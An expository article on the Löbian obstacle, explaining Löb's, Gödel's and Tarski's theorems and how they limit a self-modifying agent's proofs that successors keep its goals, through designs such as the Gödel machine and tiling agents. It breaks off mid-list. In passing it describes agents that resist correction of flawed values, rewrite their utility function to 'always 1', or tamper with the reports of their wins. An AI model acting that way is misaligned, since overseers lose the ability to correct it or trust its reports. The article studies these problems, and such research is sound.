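# Proving that a self-modifying agent keeps its goals, and the limits set by Löb's theorem and self-reference

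## What would have to be proved, and the theorems of 1931 to 1955 that limit it

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and can choose to change its own code. It might swap in a faster planning routine, or write a new program to take over its work. The program that acts from then on is the agent's *successor*. A successor can rewrite itself too, so one rewrite can start a long chain of programs. *Goal stability* is the property that every successor in the chain pursues the first agent's goal. Since 2003 researchers have asked whether an agent could prove goal stability before it commits to a rewrite. Logicians found the theorems that limit such proofs between 1931 and 1955, while studying proof and computation for their own sake.

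Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the water below a marked line. It has a *self-model*, a description of its own program that it can reason about, and it is deciding whether to replace itself with a faster version. A proof that the new version keeps the goal would have to show that, under stated assumptions about the river, it moves the gates so that the water stays below the line for every possible series of sensor readings. Successful tests on a thousand days of old weather data would be reassuring, but they would not prove that the water will stay below the line the next day.

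That covers the new version only as long as it leaves its own code alone. If it can also rewrite itself, the proof must cover its successors, and theirs. These have not been written yet, so the old program cannot examine them one by one and can only reason from the rule by which the new version accepts changes. Suppose the rule is to install nothing without a proof that it keeps the water down. The old program then needs to infer that whatever the new version installs will in fact keep the water down. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from making this inference, from "provably safe" to "safe", when it reasons in the same theory as its successor. Researchers described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

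Even a complete proof of goal stability would not guarantee safe behavior. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. Its goal is harmless, but if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. A successor can likewise inherit a goal perfectly and still act on false beliefs. Stability would also preserve a bad goal if the first agent had one.

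### Wanting, proving and deciding

An agent "wants" a successor, as the word is used here, if its rule for choosing actions ranks that successor above the alternatives. Whether it would want to keep its goal therefore depends on that rule. A program that scores every option by its present goal has a reason to avoid a successor with a different goal, but a program that scores options another way may not. The theorems below have no bearing on this.

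Whether the agent can *prove* that its successor will keep the goal depends on the axioms it reasons from and on how the successor works. The theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski limit such proofs.

*Deciding* the matter with a checking program is a different problem again, because the checker must give a correct yes or no for every possible program. Rice's theorem and Kleene's recursion theorem apply to such checkers.

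These questions can have different answers. The dam program might rank goal-keeping successors above all others but have no proof about any of them. It might have a proof about one particular successor, because somebody wrote that successor with the proof in mind, even though no checker can sort all programs into those that keep the goals and those that don't. Or a proof might be available, but the program's scoring rule might give it no reason to use it.

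### Provability as a statement of arithmetic

In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms with rules for deriving sentences from them. A computer must be able to recognise an axiom and a correct use of a rule, so that it can check any finished proof line by line. The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms fix how zero, adding one, addition and multiplication behave, and they include the principle of induction: if a property holds of zero, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of all numbers. The set theory ZFC is far stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, means that a proof of φ from PA's axioms exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

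PA is about numbers, so Kurt Gödel encoded proofs as numbers so that its sentences could describe them. He gave each symbol a number, combined these into a single number for each sentence, and combined those into a single number for each list of sentences. A proof is a list of sentences, so every proof has a code number, and the mechanical checking of a proof becomes a calculation. There is then a formula of arithmetic that is true of two numbers p and x exactly when p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code x. Putting "there is a number p such that" in front of this formula and replacing x with the code of φ gives a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ, that is true exactly when φ has a proof. The □ is called the *provability box*.

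It is easy to confuse □φ with PA ⊢ φ. As Levine explains, PA ⊢ φ is an assertion that we make about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence that can itself appear as a line in a PA proof. Three rules connect them (→ means "implies"):

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because a proof is a finite object, so PA can carry out the calculation that checks it. The second holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. The third is the first rule stated as a theorem inside PA. Logicians call these the derivability conditions. They come from *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955), a four-page paper by Martin Hugo Löb, then at the University of Leeds. Löb used five conditions, four of which he took from a textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Later logicians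 found that three are enough.

None of the three leads from □φ back to φ. That step is the *soundness schema*, which has one axiom □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in this theory, then φ") for each sentence φ. Each of these implications is true, because everything PA proves is true of the whole numbers, but that doesn't show that PA can prove them.

PA can prove some of these implications. When PA proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, since an implication with a provable conclusion is itself provable. But this works for only one sentence at a time and requires a proof of φ first. The dam program needs the implication in advance, for proofs that its successor has not found yet.

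A theory can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. If PA is consistent, then for each number n it proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, because checking one number is a finite calculation. But it does not prove the single sentence that *no* number codes such a proof. *Provability Logic*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the same formula to show that "for every x, it is provable that A(x)" does not imply "it is provable that for every x, A(x)". Similarly, an agent in PA's position can confirm that any proof it has inspected does not end in 0 = 1, but it cannot prove in advance that this holds for all the proofs it has yet to see.

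### Gödel's second theorem

The missing sentence is ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not" and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It expresses that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, a consistent theory containing enough elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel proved this using a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G, so G is true exactly when PA does not prove it. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove G, because it would then also prove both □G, by the first condition, and ¬□G, by the equivalence. This argument can be carried out inside PA, which gives PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G. If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot prove ¬□⊥ either, because it would then also prove G.

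The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* makes clear that the theorem concerns only what a theory proves about itself. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. Gödel's theorems also do not apply to very weak theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Such theories are of little use to an agent that needs enough arithmetic to reason about programs and proofs.

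One can also try to avoid the theorem by changing the definition of provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser replaced "some number codes a proof of φ" with "some number codes a proof of φ, and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ". In a consistent theory, the same sentences satisfy both definitions. Yet PA does prove that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. Since ¬⊥ has a short proof, a proof of ⊥ could count only if its code were no larger than the code of that short proof, and PA can prove case by case that none of those finitely many numbers codes a proof of ⊥. This does not rule out longer proofs of ⊥, which are the ones anybody would worry about.

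A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one asserting its consistency. An agent loses more from being unable to prove the soundness schema, □φ → φ. When φ is ⊥, the schema gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove that, so it cannot prove the whole schema. Restricting the schema to very simple sentences does not help, because ⊥ can be written as 0 = 1, which is already very simple.

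### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the schema for a given sentence only if it can prove the sentence itself. This limit applies to ordinary sentences about gates and water as well as to contradictions and other oddities.

It began as a puzzle. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's G, a sentence equivalent to its *own* provability. Is it provable or not? One can argue it either way on instinct. Löb's answer was that it is provable, and a referee noticed that his method gave a more general result. (The referee was Henkin.) In its general form the theorem reads:

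> If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

So PA proves an instance of the soundness schema, "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", exactly when it proves φ itself. The same holds for ZFC and for any other theory that satisfies the three conditions and contains enough arithmetic.

The proof needs the diagonal lemma, which says that for any property of sentences that a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence S such that PA proves that S is true if and only if S has the property. Applying the lemma to the property "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), where ↔ means "if and only if". If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then each of the following lines is a theorem of PA.

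1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by the second condition again.
5. □L → □□L, which is the third condition.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
8. L, since line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L.
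9. □L, from line 8 by the first condition.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ. Only line 7 uses the assumption, and line 10 proves φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. If PA proves its own consistency, □⊥ → ⊥, then by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA does not prove φ. Then PA with ¬φ as an extra axiom is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it does not prove its own consistency. This larger theory is consistent exactly when PA does not prove φ, so it does not prove ¬□φ. Therefore PA does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, which is the contrapositive of □φ → φ.

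Even readers who accept every line of the proof often find it hard to believe that PA cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" unless it proves φ. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains this using nonstandard numbers. PA's axioms hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold in structures that contain extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Such a number can meet the formal definition of a proof's code while corresponding to a "proof" with infinitely many steps, so □φ can hold in such a structure even though φ is false there. PA proves only what holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so it cannot rule this out unless it proves φ itself.

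If PA is consistent, it cannot prove of *any* sentence that the sentence is unprovable in PA. Suppose PA proved ¬□φ for some φ. Since a contradiction implies everything, PA also proves that if ⊥ is provable, so is φ. It would therefore prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem forbids. So however long an agent reasoning in PA searches without finding a proof that a rewrite is safe, it cannot show in PA that no such proof exists.

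There is also no overlooked law about □ that would improve the position. PA proves a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on provability logic, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that adding this one principle to the basic logic of □ yields every general law about provability that PA can prove and that can be written with □ and the ordinary connectives. His result does not cover the length of proofs, which □ does not express. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length came in 2016.

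### Why not use truth instead?

If provability is so awkward, an agent might do better to reason about truth. Nobody doubts that if φ is true, then φ.

Löb ends his paper with a warning about this, which he credits in part to the referee. Take any sentence A, even a false one, and write a second sentence, B, which states that A is true if B itself is. Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, and since B is true, A is true. So if B is true, A is true. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A says. This argument is the ten-line proof with "true" in place of "provable", except that the assumption at line 7 now holds automatically.

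People can live with this paradox in English, but in a formal theory it would be a contradiction, so no theory can have a word that works like "true" for all its own sentences. Alfred Tarski's theorem makes this precise. Let F be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of φ. Then no formula Tr(x) in the language of F satisfies F ⊢ Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ.

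Tarski's argument uses the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." Suppose F is consistent and has a formula Tr such that F ⊢ Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the negation of Tr, gives a sentence S with F ⊢ S ↔ ¬Tr(⌜S⌝). Since F also proves Tr(⌜S⌝) ↔ S, it proves that S is equivalent to its own negation, so F is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. Gödel had found a version of this argument in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by means of arithmetic. He needed the notion of truth for the proof, and this led him to the liar paradox. He saw that arithmetic can define provability but not truth, and could infer that the two do not coincide.

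The undefinability of truth and the unprovability of soundness both follow from the diagonal lemma, but they are separate limits. The language of PA has a formula for provability in PA but, by Tarski's theorem, none for truth. Without a truth predicate, an agent cannot write "everything this theory proves is true" as one sentence of the theory, so it must state soundness as a schema, with a separate sentence □φ → φ for each φ. Tarski's theorem does not rule out proving the schema, because the schema does not use a truth predicate, but Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving every instance of it.

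The remedies differ too. Since PA's soundness schema is true, adding it to PA as new axioms gives a stronger theory that is still consistent, though this theory cannot prove its own soundness schema. But adding a predicate Tr that obeys Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for all sentences, including those that contain Tr, makes a theory inconsistent, because the liar sentence leads to a contradiction. Truth for one language has to be defined in a richer language.

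### Programs that examine programs

A program can list the theorems of PA by generating every possible proof in turn. If there is a proof that a given successor keeps the goal, this search will find it. If there is none, the search runs forever. While it is still running, we can't tell whether it will find one. To *decide* a question, a program must stop with the right answer, whether that answer is yes or no.

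Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop when run on that input. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

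A small program shows why. Suppose someone has a checker that can tell of any program whether it doubles every number you feed it. Take an arbitrary program P and write W:

```
W(y):
    run P on the text of P
    return 2 * y
```

If P eventually stops when it runs on its own text, W doubles every number. If P never stops, W never gets to its second line and returns nothing. So the checker's verdict on W reveals whether P stops on its own text, and Turing's argument already rules out a program that can tell this for every P. Doubling plays no special part. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* puts any program with the desired property in place of the last line. (If a program that never returns anything happens to have the property, one runs the same argument on the opposite property.)

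The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, which are easy to check. It also rules out only a method that works for all programs, so somebody may still be able to settle the question for a particular program.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, is the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs. Let f be any computable procedure that always turns a program text into another program text. Then some program n computes exactly what f(n) computes, though the two texts may differ, as they do when f only adds a blank line. For example, suppose f turns any text n into the program "print n". By the theorem, some program n behaves just like "print n", so n prints its own text.

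The standard proof constructs n in a few steps. For any program x, let b(x) be the program that runs x on x's own text, then runs the output as a program. Let k be a program that computes f(b(x)) from x, and let n be b(k). When n starts, it runs k on k's own text. The output is f(b(k)), which is f(n), and n then runs it, as required.

Kleene's theorem shows that a program can use a full description of itself without storing one. In the recipe, n rebuilds its own text from a shorter piece, k, when it needs it. This avoids an infinite regress in which the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on. So if a program could compute something when given a copy of its own code, some program can compute it without being given the copy.

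## Why an agent might keep its goals, and the first design that demands proof, from 2003

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a self-improving agent, the Gödel machine, based on the idea that a program can reason about its own text. The machine is a computer that may rewrite almost everything in its memory, but only after it proves that the rewrite will serve its goal better than carrying on as it is.

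### How the Gödel machine works

The machine's software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one, since the machine may replace it later. A proof searcher looks for rewrites of the machine's own software that provably help.

A *utility function*, u, expresses the goal as a number to maximize. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime, though any goal you can write as a formula will do. The dam program might earn one point for every hour the water stays below the line.

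The proof searcher starts from axioms in the initial software. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory. Others state whatever the designers know about the environment, possibly only as probabilities, and the rewards and penalties for events, including the penalty for using computing time. The axioms also include the utility function, standard arithmetic and probability theory. Finally, they describe the initial contents of the memory, which include the initial software itself. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that software can contain a description of itself without circularity.

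The searcher does not list all proofs in order of length. It runs small programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter programs more time. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append this axiom" or "apply this rule to these two lines", so no invalid step can get in. They also write a candidate for the machine's new software. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a *target theorem*, which compares two futures that differ in one bit of memory, the switchbit, at a time t₁ slightly ahead:

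> u(switchbit = 1 at t₁) > u(switchbit = 0 at t₁)

If the bit is 1, control passes to the candidate program, and if it is 0, the current software, including the proof searcher, keeps running. The time t₁ must be in the future because checking a proof and switching programs also take time.

Once the new program runs, it can overwrite everything in memory except the clock and the store for incoming data, which the hardware reserves. It can change the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms, the utility function and the rule that demands a target theorem. If the environment gives the most reward for pressing one lever forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher because searching wastes time. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites to be more modest, such as a faster subroutine or a different division of time between the problem solver and the proof searcher.

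### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite found in this way is "globally optimal". This means that starting the new program now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, not that the new program is the best possible. Suppose the dam program would earn 50 points if it never changed. Its searcher has found a rewrite worth 60 and, left running for another hour, would find one worth 70. Waiting is then worth nearly 70, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false and the machine should keep searching. The proof of optimality consists of little more than the observation that "leave the bit at 0" already includes everything the searcher would go on to find. The comparison leaves out any better program that the searcher would never find.

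The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough. A consistent theory can prove false sentences. If PA is consistent, for example, then so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". The axioms must be true, both about arithmetic and about the river, to guarantee that the rewrite is as good as the machine proved it to be.

According to Schmidhuber, the proof for the first rewrite also guards against a harmful second one, because it has to take account of all the later changes that the first makes possible. A single proof therefore covers the whole chain, so it has to establish a lot. If the new program will also act on proofs, the old one has to show that those proofs will lead to good actions, and the Löbian obstacle makes this difficult for the Gödel machine.

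Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility exactly. Other improvements have no proof, so the machine does not adopt them, and the same is true of any system that requires proof. Engineers routinely adopt improvements based on tests, as do some later self-modifying systems, which weakens Schmidhuber's reply that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists.

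### The argument for keeping a goal

The machine can change its utility function, but it must first prove that the change is useful by the *present* function. Schmidhuber argues that this would stop it from installing a bogus function that promises enormous rewards. Such a function does nothing for the water level, so the dam program would have no reason to adopt it.

The same reasoning applies to agents that never prove anything. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in early 2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Such a system chooses actions by their predicted effect on its present goal. If it adopted another goal, everything it did afterwards would serve that goal instead. This future is usually worse by the present goal, so the system avoids the change. The lecture version, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009),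 gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books, after which it would work against what it set out to protect.

Omohundro argues that we should expect an agent to have a utility function because agents without one waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off by its own standards. A self-improving agent would have a reason to remove this flaw. The argument supports the premise for agents that notice their inconsistencies and are able to fix them, but it doesn't show that every capable program has a utility function.

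Omohundro also gives three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, such as maximizing the time for which the stored function has the value zero. An agent might also save memory by deleting parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. An agent that would lose by retaliating cannot make a believable threat to retaliate. If it rewrites itself to value revenge and lets its opponents see the new code, the threat becomes believable, and the agent may never have to carry it out. Here the agent judges its successor by its present goal, as the argument supposes, and changes the goal as a result.

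### Three ways to score a rewrite

Hibbard (2011) gave an early formal version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proving that a certain agent will never modify its utility function. But this agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, so it stays as it is in a tie. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) dropped this condition in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and asked which agents the argument covers.

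In their model every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The agent ranks actions with a *value function*, and Everitt and colleagues compare three. Write h′ for the history after the next step, E for the expected value, and γ for a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less:

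```
hedonistic:  E[ u_next(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy) ]
ignorant:    E[ u_now(h′)  + γ · V(h′, present policy) ]
realistic:   E[ u_now(h′)  + γ · V(h′, next policy) ]
```

V is the value of everything after that step, computed in the same way. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the modified agent would do.

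Their running example is a chess program whose text interface has a bug. The program can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it now gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, wins 60% of its games, and plays one game per step with γ = 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the games ahead are worth 6. After the change it would have no reason to prefer good moves, so suppose it would then win 10% of its games.

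| Value function | Keep the utility function | Change it to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keeps it |

The ignorant agent sees a tie because it expects to keep playing just as well. If it happens to make the change, its true score drops to 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind. Changing the utility function to "always 1" is optimal for every hedonistic agent. Ignorant agents calculate the same value whether or not they modify themselves, so they may damage themselves by accident. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every successor it chooses acts as well as that policy would have, judged by the agent's first utility function. A successor that acted worse after any possible observation would lower the expected score, and the agent could have done better by keeping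 its old policy. The agent may still change its code in ways that don't lower the expected score, for instance to run faster.

They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modification and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. "Harmless" here means that the agent loses nothing, as measured by its original utility function, in the course of events that its own actions bring about. A successor might still behave badly in situations that those actions never lead to.

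The proof assumes that the agent evaluates outcomes correctly, knows what each modification would do to its behavior, and picks the best option however much calculation that requires. An actual agent would have to work out how its successor would behave, which raises questions of proof. Everitt and colleagues name learning about the effects of self-modification as an important next step.

They also assume that the first utility function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, the realistic agent will resist correction. It may stop itself from learning better values, or give up exploring because exploration lowers its expected score. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

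### When the environment holds the program

In the designs described so far, only the agent could change its program. But a real agent runs on a physical computer, which its owners can reprogram and whose memory a power surge can scramble. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) therefore defines the agent as part of its environment, in two steps. In the first, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. In the second, the environment also does the agent's computing, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

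Separate actions and observations then become unnecessary. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, and let ρ be the probability, according to the best available model of the world, that these contents follow from the earlier ones. The value of a history is

> V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

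Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial patch has to develop ways of avoiding them. The designers use the utility function to compare initial programs, and it need not appear anywhere in the patch. For such an agent, goal stability has to mean that what its successors do continues to score well by the designers' function, even if no successor carries a copy of it.

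Orseau and Ring acknowledge that an embedded agent affects the world just by calculating the consequences of its actions, so the calculation is self-referential. They avoid this problem by computing the value of every candidate initial program from outside and picking the highest-valued one. Their definition therefore determines which program is best, but gives the agent no way to prove anything about its successors.

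### Accepting each statement but not all of them

A puzzle from the philosophy of mathematics shows what can go wrong when a reasoner does this from the inside. Weaver raised it in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) against a standard account of predicativism, the view that mathematicians must build sets up from below. On that account, a predicativist can accept each statement in a certain infinite series but not the whole series. Weaver objected that the step from one statement to the next is essentially the same every time, so anyone who understands induction should be able to accept them all at once.

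In its general form, the objection applies to any rational reasoner. If we can show that the reasoner would accept every statement in a set S, the reasoner should see this too, and should then accept something beyond S, such as that S is consistent. So S was not a complete list of what the reasoner would accept. Weaver considers several replies. The reasoner might not recognize infinite sets, or the language might be unable to express the consistency of S. The reasoner might also see that every statement in S has an acceptable proof but be unable to go from this to accepting them all. Weaver finds it difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would block this last step, but a machine that reasons in PA cannot take it, because it lacks the soundness schema.

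*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine that may perform an action only after it has proved a certain sentence φ. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved φ, the machine knows that φ is provable (□φ) but cannot infer φ from this. It therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Most of the paper's examples come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the Löbian obstacle the same year.

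One could let the machine act on a proof of □φ as well as on a proof of φ. This solves the assistant's problem, but not the problem of sentences about infinitely many cases. Suppose the dam program is allowed to install a new version only if it proves "for every n, the nth successor keeps the water below the line". Suppose it has proved that, for every n, the nth case is provable. It still cannot conclude that all the cases hold, and it may have no proof that the general sentence is provable, so letting it act on □φ does not help.

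Weaver shows that a stronger theory would not help. Like PA, any consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a computer can list can prove, for each particular number, that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in that theory. It can also prove that each of these cases is provable, because if some number did code such a proof, the theory would be inconsistent and would prove everything. If the theory could always go from "each case is provable" to "all cases hold", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

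## The Löbian obstacle, stated in 2013

A proof that approves one rewrite of a Gödel machine must also cover later rewrites, including those that successors adopt based on their own proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this part of the problem separately in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, and refined their results at workshops held in November 2012 and April 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wanted a design that *tiles*, meaning that agents of that design approve successors of the same design indefinitely. The simplest design that requires proof does not tile, because such an agent cannot approve even a copy of itself.

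### A parent, a child and two registers

In one example, an agent controls two memory registers. Its goal is to set them to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, which earns it 20 points. It gets 0 points if it leaves them alone and loses 1,000 points for any other setting. It takes an action only if it has proved that the action will either reach the goal or leave the registers unchanged.

The answer is 2 and 6. Suppose the agent hasn't worked this out and would rather build a faster program to do the job. Call the agent the parent and the new program the child. The parent reads the child's code and sees that the child follows the same cautious rule and looks for proofs in the same theory, T. Let S(x, y) be the sentence "x + y = 8 and x · y = 12". From the code, the parent can prove in T:

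> For all x and y, if the child sets the registers to x and y, then □S(x, y).

To satisfy its own rule, it has to prove:

> For all x and y, if the child sets the registers to x and y, then S(x, y).

The parent could build the child if it had the second statement, because the child would then either reach the goal or do nothing. To derive the second statement from the first, the parent needs □S(x, y) → S(x, y) for every pair of numbers x and y.

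The product of 3 and 5 is 15, so T proves that S(3, 5) is false. The implication "if S(3, 5) is provable, then S(3, 5)" therefore amounts to "S(3, 5) is not provable". But a consistent theory containing PA cannot prove that any given sentence is unprovable in it. So the parent can't rule out that the child will "prove" that 3 times 5 is 12 and lose 1,000 points, even though this could happen only if T, which the parent relies on for all its own decisions, were inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, the implication is provable only for the pairs that T proves correct, which are 2 and 6 in either order. The parent therefore doesn't build the child, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

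The parent has other options in an example this small. It could calculate what the child will do, or find the answer itself. It could also build a child with a different rule, such as "add and multiply the two numbers before setting the registers". T proves that the usual procedures for adding and multiplying give correct results, so the parent can approve that child.

Neither way out works in general. The dam program's goal covers every possible series of sensor readings, and no successor can try them all before it acts, so the successor has to rely on proofs. A parent also gains little by building a child smarter than itself if it must work out each of the child's actions in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff adopt the *Vingean principle*, which requires an agent to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. In the example, the parent reasons about "all x and y" and never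 about the pair that the child will choose.

### A hierarchy of theories

A parent can approve a child that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA plus, for each formula φ, the axiom "for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". These axioms express that PA's theorems are true. They are slightly more general than the soundness schema for single sentences because the parent needs a result that covers all x and y at once. A parent that reasons in T₁ can complete the argument about a child that reasons in PA. If the child sets the registers to x and y, then PA proves S(x, y), so S(x, y) is true.

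The child's theory must lack something that the parent's theory has. Suppose the child's theory contained all the parent's axioms, and the parent could prove this. The child's theory would then prove everything the parent's theory proves. Since the parent trusts everything the child's theory proves, the parent would also prove that everything its own theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the parent's theory would then prove every sentence.

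Adding soundness axioms for T₁ gives T₂, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁₀ can build a child that reasons in T₉, which can build one that reasons in T₈, until the last agent reasons in PA. That agent can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in PA or in a stronger theory.

The first agent can start higher if the theories are indexed by ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2. The theory T_ω combines the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest, T_ω₊₁ adds soundness axioms for T_ω, and so on. A parent in T_ω can trust a child in Tₙ for any whole number n, but it has to pick one. If it picks a million, the child can start a chain of at most a million further successors. Starting higher postpones the choice, but the chain of trust still ends because every strictly decreasing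 sequence of ordinals is finite.

An agent in T_ω can allow for more rewrites than any computer will have time to make, but each successor can prove less than its parent. *Goodstein sequences* illustrate what is lost in the step from T₁ to PA.

To build one, write a starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. The sequence that starts from 4 begins like this:

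| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, yet Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The number of steps this one takes has more than 120 million digits. The ordinals in the last column get smaller at every step, so the sequence cannot go on forever, for the same reason that every chain of trust must end.

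PA can carry out this argument for any one starting number, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0. T₁ can prove this, because it proves that PA has a proof for each starting number, and its soundness axioms turn that into the general statement. So a parent that reasons in T₁ could prove that a routine for running any Goodstein sequence to its end always stops, and could approve the routine on that basis, while its child, which reasons in PA, could not.

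### What a solution should provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want four things from a solution, and a descending hierarchy provides none of them.

- **Indefinitely tiling trust.** An agent should be able to approve a successor that can approve another, without end and without each generation having to reason in a weaker theory.
- **Coherent belief in general statements.** If an agent proves that φ(n) is provable for every n, it should be able to conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. An agent in PA cannot do this for Goodstein sequences.
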